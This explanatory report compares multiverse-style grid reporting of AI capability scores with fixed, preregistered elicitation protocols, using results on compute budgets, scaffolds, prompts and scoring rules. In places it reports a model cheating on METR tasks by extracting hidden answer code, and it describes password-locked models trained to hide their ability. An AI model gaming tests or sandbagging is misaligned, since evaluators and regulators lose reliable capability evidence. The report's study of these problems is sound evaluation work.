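# Multiverse and specification-curve reporting of AI capability scores, compared with fixed elicitation protocols

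## What is a fixed elicitation protocol, and what can a single score hide?

Evaluators test what an AI model can do by giving it a set of tasks, grading its answers and reporting a score, usually the share of tasks it solved. A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of this kind for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the usual targets in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025): help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that do AI research on their own.

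Safety decisions depend on AI capability scores. By April 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or a halt. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a model reaches a threshold, some frameworks require the developer to put a listed set of safeguards in place, while others require it to assess the remaining risk again with safeguards on.

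Developers use scores to judge a model's safety in several ways. They may compare the new model with an older one already judged safe, and be reassured if the new one scores consistently lower on biology tests. They may test for a single skill that experts think novices lack, such as hands-on laboratory work. Or they may have novices work through a mock-up of the dangerous steps, with and without the model, and measure how much the model helps. The comparison with an older model requires giving both models the same test. The skill test requires finding out whether the model has the skill under any conditions that a determined user could arrange. One test set-up rarely serves both purposes well, which causes much of the difficulty with fixed protocols.

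### The configuration behind a score

Testing a model requires deciding how to run it. Elicitation means drawing out what a trained model can do, through prompts, tools, agent software, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. A configuration is one complete set of such choices and has five dimensions.

- The prompt is the text that the model receives with each question. Most prompting strategies amount to templates into which the evaluator drops the question, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, point out. A template may contain a few solved examples, or an instruction to reason step by step.
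- The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory or several steps. With a scaffold the model can run commands, look things up online or revise a first attempt. Some scaffolds have several copies of the model criticise one another's answers.
- Sampling settings control how much chance enters into the model's choice of each next word. The best known is temperature. Answers vary somewhat even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a testing network of nine countries and the European Union.
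- The compute budget limits how much text the model may write on its way to an answer, how much reasoning effort it spends and how many attempts it gets.
- Fine-tuning is further training on a modest number of examples after the main training has ended. An evaluator might use it to make the model better at handling tools, or to stop it refusing.

NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators record whether the developer's safeguards were on and which company served the model, since two providers can run the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision.

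The evaluator still has to turn answers into a number. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, mostly reports pass rates. The common one is pass@k, which UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the proportion of tasks that the model solved at least once in k separate attempts. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving each task on each attempt, it will score about 10 percent with one attempt per task and about 65 percent with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees either one without its k learns very little. The reader also can't tell from a pass rate whether a software bug made some tasks unsolvable, or whether the evaluators put little work into elicitation.

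The shortfall from weak elicitation is called the elicitation gap. It is the difference between the score an evaluator obtained and the best score the model could have reached. If S(c) is the score under configuration c, and c₀ is the configuration the evaluator used, the gap is the maximum of S(c) over all the configurations a user could realistically arrange, minus S(c₀). Nobody knows that maximum, so an evaluator can only learn a lower bound on the gap, when somebody later gets a higher score. The gap can be large. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, cites research that found gains from elicitation comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute.

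### Writing the plan down first

A fixed protocol is a single configuration that the evaluator chooses and writes down before testing, and its score is the reported result. Choosing early is the simplest defence against picking a configuration because its score is convenient. A protocol for testing laboratory knowledge might specify a particular set of 200 questions, an exact prompt, no tools, temperature zero, one attempt per question, the model as released, and the share of correct answers as the score. Preregistration lets outsiders check the result against the plan, which the evaluator records publicly, or with a third party, before anyone has seen results. NAAIMES calls preregistration best practice, and in its version evaluators review and approve the experiments, and even draft the reports of results, before they set up the model for testing.

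The most detailed template is PREP-Eval, the Pre-registration and Reporting Protocol for AI Evaluations. Carro, Burnell and colleagues adapted it from a 1990s standard for data-mining projects and divided it into six phases.

1. Goals. The evaluators write down why they are testing, what they are testing and what would count as a successful evaluation, for instance a confidence interval below some width. They list budget, staff, deadlines and what could go wrong.
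2. Design. They survey existing tests, then pick one or build their own, and justify the pick on better grounds than popularity. They also specify the analysis: which summary figures they will compute and how they will express uncertainty.
3. Plan. They draft a project plan, circulate it for comment and submit everything so far to a time-stamped repository. The registration can be public, or private and open only to a review board, and they may leave out sensitive details.
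4. Data collection. They prepare the data, try the set-up on a small pilot, repair what the pilot shows to be broken, document the repair and run the full test.
5. Analysis. They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and then check its assumptions and any odd results.
6. Conclusions and review. They write up findings and limitations, and complete the registration with a final report that explains each departure from the plan.

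Carro and colleagues recommend registering, at a minimum, at the end of phase 3 and again at the end of phase 6. The planning checklists focus on goals, methods and analysis, and the instruction to record the configurations that evaluators ran is in the phase 4 checklist. A team that wanted a strictly fixed protocol would have to write its whole configuration into the phase 3 plan.

The main benefit of a fixed protocol is that nobody can choose which result to report after seeing the scores. Carro and colleagues list the ways a developer can make its own system look better: report only the benchmarks on which it does well, test it on data from its training, compare it with rivals only where it does better, or choose the metric that gives the best result. They found that recent model documentation from the largest developers gives very little information on why the developers selected their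 benchmarks and whether they ran others. Medicine had the same problem with drug trials, and most jurisdictions now require investigators to register their methods and analysis plans in advance.

A fixed protocol also makes models comparable, up to a point. It is cheap because each model needs only one configuration, which matters a lot to outside evaluators on small budgets. NAAIMES still treats it as an open question whether versions of a test that use less compute are good practice.

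There is little direct evidence of how well preregistration works for AI tests. The six worked examples that accompany PREP-Eval are five existing studies, which the team re-described in the new format, and one hypothetical case, so none of them shows what happens when evaluators register first and test later. The argument for preregistration rests on experience in medicine and psychology. General testing practice is also young. NIST, the American standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran to March 31, 2026, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

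An evaluator can also run the test in private, look at the result and then register a "plan" that leads to it, a loophole that matters more in AI than in medicine. Carro and colleagues call this post-registration and argue that public feedback discourages it, because reviewers may demand changes to a study that has secretly finished. That seems right for an outside evaluator who has no access to the model until the plan is registered. But a developer has the model from the first day of training and can test it as often as it likes before registering anything.

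### Why good elicitation is adaptive

The deeper objection to fixing a configuration in advance is that skilled evaluators do not work that way. UK AISI wrote its elicitation protocol as a checklist for its own researchers, and each step depends on what they saw in the one before. They establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompt technique that might raise performance. They share negative as well as positive results so that colleagues don't repeat failed approaches. The institute describes the work as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

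Scores from a fixed protocol are less comparable when the prompt transfers poorly between models. Suppose an evaluator tuned a prompt on last year's model and then froze it. This year's model may do badly with that prompt for reasons unrelated to ability, in which case the two scores do not measure the same thing, even though the conditions were identical. NAAIMES recommends always grading answers the same way across models, but generating them the same way only if the evaluator's purpose calls for it, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

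These failures can be trivial. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, gives the examples of agent software that accidentally cuts off the task instructions and an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left. An evaluator who had to follow a fixed protocol would record both as the model being unable to do the task.

METR recommends adapting elicitation according to set rules. The evaluator works on a development set of tasks and sorts every failure into one of three kinds. Spurious failures, such as bugs and refusals, have an easy and general fix, so the evaluator corrects them even in the final test. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, have no obvious fix, so the evaluator tries to reduce them on the development set but doesn't correct them in the final test. Tradeoffs are failures where a fix for one task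 would cause trouble on another, and the evaluator may treat them as either spurious or real. The evaluator stops after dealing with every major type of failure, or with the five most important ones if new types keep appearing. METR said it had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

NAAIMES gives a similar rule for the data. Evaluators should explore on two to five items, tune on 70 to 80 percent of the rest and keep the other 20 to 30 percent untouched for the reported score, though it calls these percentages only a rule of thumb. Reporting a score on fewer items makes it less precise. If a model gets about half the questions right on a 200-question test, the standard error of its score is 3.5 percentage points when all 200 count and 7.1 points when only 50 do.

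An evaluator can preregister a procedure for adapting, which improves on freezing one prompt. PREP-Eval also allows adaptation, since evaluators may depart from the plan if they explain why. But the procedure still ends with one configuration and one score, and where the team stops depends on its skill, time and patience. Two honest teams could follow the same rules and get quite different scores. NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep records of the settings they tried and discarded. Unless they publish those records, readers can't tell whether the reported score was typical of the settings they tried or an outlier.

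A single configuration may also represent some users better than others. UK AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical ability, subject expertise and access to computing power. A plain prompt with no tools may reflect an amateur's use of the model fairly well, but not that of a well-funded group with its own engineers.

### Selection towards a high score and a low one

Developers want high scores when they are selling a model, and most discussion of cherry-picking is about this incentive. At a capability threshold the incentive reverses, because a low score lets the developer avoid adding safeguards or delaying a release. A company can face both incentives at the same time, wanting a high score on a coding benchmark for its customers and a low score on a hacking test for its safety framework, although the two tests draw on many of the same skills.

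Choosing which configuration to report can change the reported score even when the configurations make no real difference. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, whatever the prompt or temperature, and a developer tries twenty configurations. By luck alone, the highest score will average about 57 percent and the lowest about 43. If the threshold is 50 percent, the developer can report a genuine result on either side of it. Real differences between configurations would widen the spread.

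METR wrote its guidelines to guard against scores that understate a model's ability. Evaluators with several versions of a model or scaffold should use the one that performs best. They have some discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat, but they must not use it to lower the total, and METR treats a significant drop after such changes as evidence of gaming. METR also raises the possibility that a developer has altered the model so that it fails the particular tasks in the test but keeps most of the underlying ability.

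Preregistration guards against after-the-fact selection equally well whether a developer wants a high score or a low one, but it doesn't guard against selection beforehand. A developer that wants a low score can register a bare prompt, no tools and a small compute budget, follow the plan exactly, and publish a result that no auditor could fault on procedure. Weak elicitation hurts the developer on a sales benchmark, but it helps when the score needs to stay below a threshold. A rule that the evaluator must fix the configuration in advance therefore needs another rule about how good the configuration has to be. METR's best-version rule is one attempt, but it relies on the evaluator having looked hard enough for the best version, which brings back the problem of effort.

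Instead of choosing a single configuration, an evaluator can declare a set of defensible options on each dimension, combine them into a grid, run the model in every cell and report every score. Three prompts, two scaffolds, two temperatures, three compute budgets and a choice between the released and a fine-tuned model make 72 configurations. Psychologists and statisticians developed this method, called multiverse analysis, for studies that could reasonably be analyzed in many ways. The Frontier Model Forum already recommends a small part of it, asking the same biology question in several wordings to check that a score reflects knowledge and not phrasing. Readers of the full grid can see the score a seller would have advertised, the score that suits a developer near a threshold and every score in between, along with the choices that produced each. The developer may still try to influence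 which options go into the grid.

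## How much does an AI model's score change with the test configuration?

Running a grid is useful only if scores differ between its cells, and for current models they do. The compute budget and the scaffold matter most. On long tasks that involve tools, either can shift a score by tens of percentage points. Prompt wording usually changes the strongest models' scores by only a few points, though a score occasionally collapses when a format suits a model badly. Scoring rules, which evaluators apply after the model has finished, can change a headline result by a factor of twenty if the model often cheats.

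### Compute budget

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI measured how scores grow with the amount of compute a model may use while it works. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks and counted compute in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

Six models took the five main benchmarks: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. All used the same simple scaffold, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model (compaction). The model could submit an answer up to 999 times, but a second model ended the run after three or more submissions in a row gave essentially the same answer.

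The team ran each task ten times. In five runs, the model was told only that the grader had received its answer. In the other five, it was told whether the answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer. For two cyberattack benchmarks, the team reused UK AISI data from very similar runs with feedback. In those runs, ten models attempted 71 short hacking challenges with 50 million tokens per run, and five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack, with 100 million tokens per run.

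The score at a budget of t tokens is the average score of all runs, counting only runs that had reached their best answer by token t. One long run therefore gives a score for every smaller budget. The gains below are in points, averaged over the six models. The gains in the last two columns overlap because submitting again also uses tokens.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain from usual to tested budget | Gain from submitting again |
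|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Solves expert-level mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | +6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Answers expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | +17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Completes tasks at a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | +10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solves real software engineering tasks | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | +14.4 |
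| HealthBench (Hard) | Answers health questions, graded on a doctors' rubric | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | +14.2 |

The averages are rough. The FrontierMath gain has a spread of ±11.0 points, and the team used only 12 of its problems, so each problem is worth more than 8 points. The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the starting point, because some evaluators already allow millions of tokens there. The gain is large if the comparison starts at 1 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post that summarises this research, puts the improvement from 1 to 10 million tokens at about 25 percent.

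On HealthBench, the scores of all six models flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. The team called a curve flat if it was rising by less than one point for each tenfold increase in budget (about 0.3 points per doubling). On TerminalBench all six were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on the hacking challenges at 50 million, so those scores are lower bounds. UK AISI explains the difference by saying that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, which it can't do when answering a health question.

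HealthBench scores still rose by 14 points when models could submit repeatedly. This is partly because the main analysis counts each run's best submission, even when the model couldn't know which one was best. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the runs without feedback by only their first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A user who can't grade the answers would see performance closer to these lower scores.

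Feedback on correctness helped most on HLE, where submitting again added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points, and on the other three benchmarks feedback made no statistically significant difference. Whether a configuration should include feedback depends on the user the evaluator has in mind. Someone writing an exploit can run it to see whether it works, but someone asking for expert judgement usually has no similar way to check the answer.

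An evaluator can also split a fixed budget into several shorter runs and report pass@k. Using ten runs instead of one raised the average score from 50.1 to 78.4 percent on HealthBench and from 41.7 to 60.6 percent on HLE, but added only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. An evaluator who chose many short runs when testing an older model could therefore understate a newer model's capability by keeping the same protocol.

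The effect of token budget on cyber tasks is especially relevant to safety thresholds. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), joint work with the security company Irregular, reported that about 8 percent of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the score. As an illustration, the institute suggests that a model with 5 percent success at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold. A run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

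Small token budgets cut off long tasks first. UK AISI compared the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take, using 78 of its own hacking challenges and 211 software tasks from METR. The tokens required grew roughly in proportion to human time. A task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week-long task needs billions. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

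Budget limits therefore distort time horizons. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. UK AISI estimates that the most capable models on its cyber tasks have 80 percent time horizons of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also make better use of the extra tokens, so the trend in time horizons among models released over the past year is about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. If growth is exponential, the doubling time is a little over a third shorter.

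Both horizons come from fitted curves. The evidence for very large budgets is strongest in cybersecurity, and the March post cites METR results suggesting that gains at high budgets may not hold for all software tasks. McFadyen and colleagues used only one scaffold, so they can't tell whether a better one would have changed the curves.

### Scaffold

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two widely quoted scores from the same day in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, scored Astra at 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

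The harnesses differ in what information the model carries forward. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

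| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous figures come from different effort levels, max and high, but the gap between harnesses at max effort is still 36 points. The effect of effort also depends on the harness, which an evaluator would miss by varying one setting at a time. Effort changes the score by 45 points under the Standard harness but by about 3 under the Provider Adapter, partly because scores there are already close to 100 percent. More effort does not always help, since Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort in the Standard harness. Extra spending doesn't explain the adapter's advantage, because its runs were cheaper at every effort level.

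OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the same effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score and in promoting its own programming interface, but ARC Prize's later tests on Astra point in the same direction.

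ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. It now publishes both scores with labels, because scores from different harnesses are not comparable. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did this too. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness.

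Controlled comparisons on other benchmarks show smaller and less regular effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a preregistered test of three scaffolds on five models, using 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work between three roles, one of which reviews progress. Planner-then-executor makes the model write a full plan before using any tools. Each model tried each question three times in each scaffold.

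On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent with the worst scaffold and 84 percent with the best, a gap of 28 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. That held on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25 points for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus, but not on the harder ones, where they were 26, 22 and 28. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only about 6 points on the harder questions.

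Starace's 28-point gap leaves out runs that failed because of an error in Anthropic's interface. The gap shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. Tools may also account for a good part of it, because ReAct had a different set from the other two scaffolds. Those two had identical tools, and in Starace's regression they helped Opus by almost the same amount relative to ReAct. Haiku is a cleaner case, because planner-then-executor did clearly worse than both alternatives on the easier questions. Starace ran the study alone. Reasoning was switched off for every model to save money, so the gaps could differ in the models' normal mode.

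METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found almost no difference in time horizon between METR's own general scaffolds and commercial coding products. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It ran GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate each action, and in OpenAI's Codex. METR then randomly resampled the tasks many times and compared time horizons each time. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5 percent. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

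These results are compatible if a scaffold matters most when it takes away something the model relies on. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning as they work, and the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded it. METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well, though how well a scaffold works depends on the model. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so using a single scaffold for both would have favoured one of them. Scaffolds may affect other outcomes less than capability, since Gringras found small scaffold effects on safety benchmarks once the question format stayed the same.

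### Prompt wording and format

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that scores can vary widely with the prompt. Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats that meant the same thing, though most gaps were smaller. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked higher. Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, which scored only 9.38 percent with the worst prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects these results.

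Studying one kind of change at a time can't show how changes combine. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied several features of the prompt together, including the instruction wording, the punctuation between parts of the prompt and the labels on the answer options. This produced thousands of versions of each question and a public dataset of more than 250 million prompts and outputs. The design is close to a full grid, but only for changes to the prompt. Some questions were hard in every version, which suggests that models get them wrong because of limited ability rather than phrasing. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt made models less sensitive to the other changes.

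Tests on recent models give mixed results. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no special prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within 2 points across all three. But frontier models scored 97 to 99 percent on these questions, which left little room for their scores to vary. A prompt that raised the odds of a correct answer by 65 percent would move a model from 50 percent to about 62, but it would move a model at 98 percent only to 98.8, a change that would be easy to miss.

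Small changes in score can still matter when the leading models are close together. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typing errors in the questions lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by about 2 percent, which was enough to reorder the leaderboard. The study's frontier models showed sensitivity "qualitatively similar" to that of smaller open models.

Large failures still occur. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36 and 67 percent on five legal classification tasks with the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes solved examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored at least 87 percent on all five with the same prompt. Without the examples, GPT-5.4 reached 92.9 percent on one of the tasks. Solved examples made models steadier on average in *DOVE*, but here they seem to have sharply lowered one model's score. An evaluator who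 had fixed the standard prompt in advance would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was poor at legal classification.

Strong models have probably become less sensitive to wording on ordinary questions, but it's unclear by how much, because the old and new figures come from different tasks and prompts. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, reports that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples but still react to phrasing, the required output format and the available tools. This suggests that a grid of test configurations should include fewer paraphrases and more formats that differ in structure.

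### Fine-tuning

The elicitation gap depends on an unknown maximum, so it is also hard to measure how much ability fine-tuning recovers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password showed how much ability fine-tuning had to recover. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. Without demonstrations, training on grades of the model's own attempts often worked too.

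Fine-tuning may restore an ability that researchers hid by fine-tuning more easily than it draws out one that an ordinary model has never learned to use, so the results may not carry over to ordinary models. Fine-tuning can also teach a skill instead of drawing it out. Researchers can check for this by giving a weaker model the same training. If it improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill. The distinction matters less when estimating what a malicious user could achieve, since anyone able to fine-tune the model could also teach it the skill.

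### Scoring and statistical modelling

An analysis choice is a decision that an evaluator makes after the model has answered. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of why these choices matter. METR (2026) ran the model on its standard software tasks to estimate its 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

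METR's standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this left no data for several of the longest tasks. All three results use the same runs. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes it could have. METR considered none of the figures robust and relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also thinks the prompt and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the configuration and the scoring rule are not independent.

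Even without cheating, a time horizon depends on the curve that the evaluator fits. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the calculation. The probability that a model completes a task is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon when the slope is 1 and a sixteenth when it is 0.5.

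This curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which tends to raise the 50 percent horizon and lower the 80 percent one. A METR researcher showed the effect by editing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the edited results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

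Fitting other reasonable curves changed Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80 percent horizon by a factor of 2. METR had also found that a penalty term mistakenly made every curve too shallow, and fixing it lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. Older models' horizons changed less because those models fail enough of the tasks for the data to constrain the curve. The longest task in the set takes a human less than 30 hours, so analysis choices affect the most capable models' horizons most.

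The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models changed by 5 to 10 percent. A handful of AI research tasks caused nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at that type of work. A METR researcher considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty in the time horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. Testing a grid of prompts, scaffolds and budgets would not reduce this uncertainty, because every configuration would use the same tasks.

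## What are multiverse analysis and specification curves?

Grid reporting began as a response to a problem that usually arises after an experiment, when researchers turn raw data into a result. They must decide which participants to exclude, how to group the rest and which statistical model to fit. Short et al. (2026) write in *Multicurious*, a guide for several disciplines, that these choices are often defensible but rarely follow from strong theory. Published papers usually report the result of only one combination of choices.

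A multiverse analysis reports the result of every reasonable combination of analysis choices. Each combination is called a specification and corresponds to a configuration in an AI test. A specification curve plots all the results in order of size, with a panel below showing which choices produced each one.

### The garden of forking paths

Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if there were no effect. A researcher who tries enough analyses, a practice known as p-hacking or fishing, will probably find a significant result by luck. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers can have the same problem without fishing, even if they run only one analysis.

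They write the data as y, the test as T and the researcher's choices (whom to exclude, how to code the answers, which comparison to make) as φ. They distinguish four ways of testing a hypothesis:

- Only one test is possible, T(y).
- The researcher fixes the choices before seeing the data, T(y; φ), as in preregistration.
- The researcher runs one test but picks it after seeing the data, T(y; φ(y)), and would have picked another if the data had been different. This is the garden of forking paths.
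- The researcher runs many tests and reports the best, T(y; φ_best(y)). This is fishing.

A p-value describes what would happen over many repetitions of a study. If other data would have led a researcher to run other tests, the researcher had more chances of a significant result than the p-value takes into account. Gelman and Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths and believe that many researchers are in it. When critics point this out, the researchers hear an accusation of fishing and reply that they ran only one test, but the problem can arise even if they did.

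One of their examples is an imaginary study of whether Democrats do better on a maths problem about health care and Republicans on one about the military. The researcher might find the pattern only among men and explain that men are more ideological, or find it only among women and explain that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher could also leave out independents, or compare partisans with everyone else. Each of these analyses would look like a natural test of the original idea.

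AI evaluators can end up in the same position, since skilled elicitation is adaptive. An evaluator may look for bugs in the agent software after a surprisingly low score but not after a plausible one. Even if the evaluator acts honestly and reports only one score, that score depends on a choice they would have made differently if the first result had been different.

### One study analysed 210 ways

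*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) gave the method its name. Its example was a study that co-author Gelman had already criticised with Loken. Durante, Rae and Griskevicius had reported in 2013 that ovulation made single women less religious and more likely to vote for Barack Obama, and had the opposite effect on women in relationships. They surveyed 275 women about religion in their first study and 502 about religion and politics in their second.

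Steegen et al. kept the original statistical tests and varied only the steps that prepared the data, all of which were analysis choices made after the women had answered. Where possible, they took the options from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, so that the original team would find it hard to call those options unreasonable.

- **Fertile days.** There were five ways of dividing women into high and low fertility. The original study counted days 7 to 14 of the cycle as high and days 17 to 25 as low. The other four came from the group's other papers.
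- **Next period.** There were three ways of estimating when a woman's next period would start. Only two were possible in the first study, which hadn't asked women for the expected date.
- **Relationship status.** One answer on the questionnaire was "dating or involved with only one partner". The original study counted these women as single. Steegen et al. also counted them as being in a relationship, or left them out.
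- **Irregular cycles.** Women with unusually short or long cycles could stay in, or the researchers could exclude them using either of two measures of cycle length.
- **Uncertain dates.** Women who weren't sure of the dates they gave could stay in or drop out.

The first study had 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations and the second had 270. Steegen et al. removed 60 inconsistent combinations from each, such as those that used a woman's reported cycle length for one step and her calculated length for another. That left 120 and 210 data sets, and they ran the original test on every one.

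| Outcome | Data sets | p-value in the original paper | Share of data sets with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 120 | 0.012 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second study | 210 | 0.004 | 42% |
| Attitudes to economic policy | 210 | not significant | 8% |
| Attitudes to social policy | 210 | 0.001 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 210 | 0.004 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 210 | 0.002 | 57% |

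In the first study, only 7 of the 120 data sets gave a significant effect on religiosity, and the original paper had used one of them. If there were no effect, about 5 percent of the data sets would give a significant result on average. For four of the other outcomes, the specifications split into two roughly equal groups that supported different conclusions.

Steegen et al. also put the p-values for those four outcomes in a table with one cell per specification, which shows where the disagreement came from. For social attitudes, it came mostly from the ambiguous relationship question. The effect was nearly always significant when women who were dating counted as single, and not significant when they counted as in a relationship. For religiosity in the second study, the definition of fertile days also mattered a lot, while the rules for excluding women made little difference. Voting and donation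 preferences showed no clear pattern.

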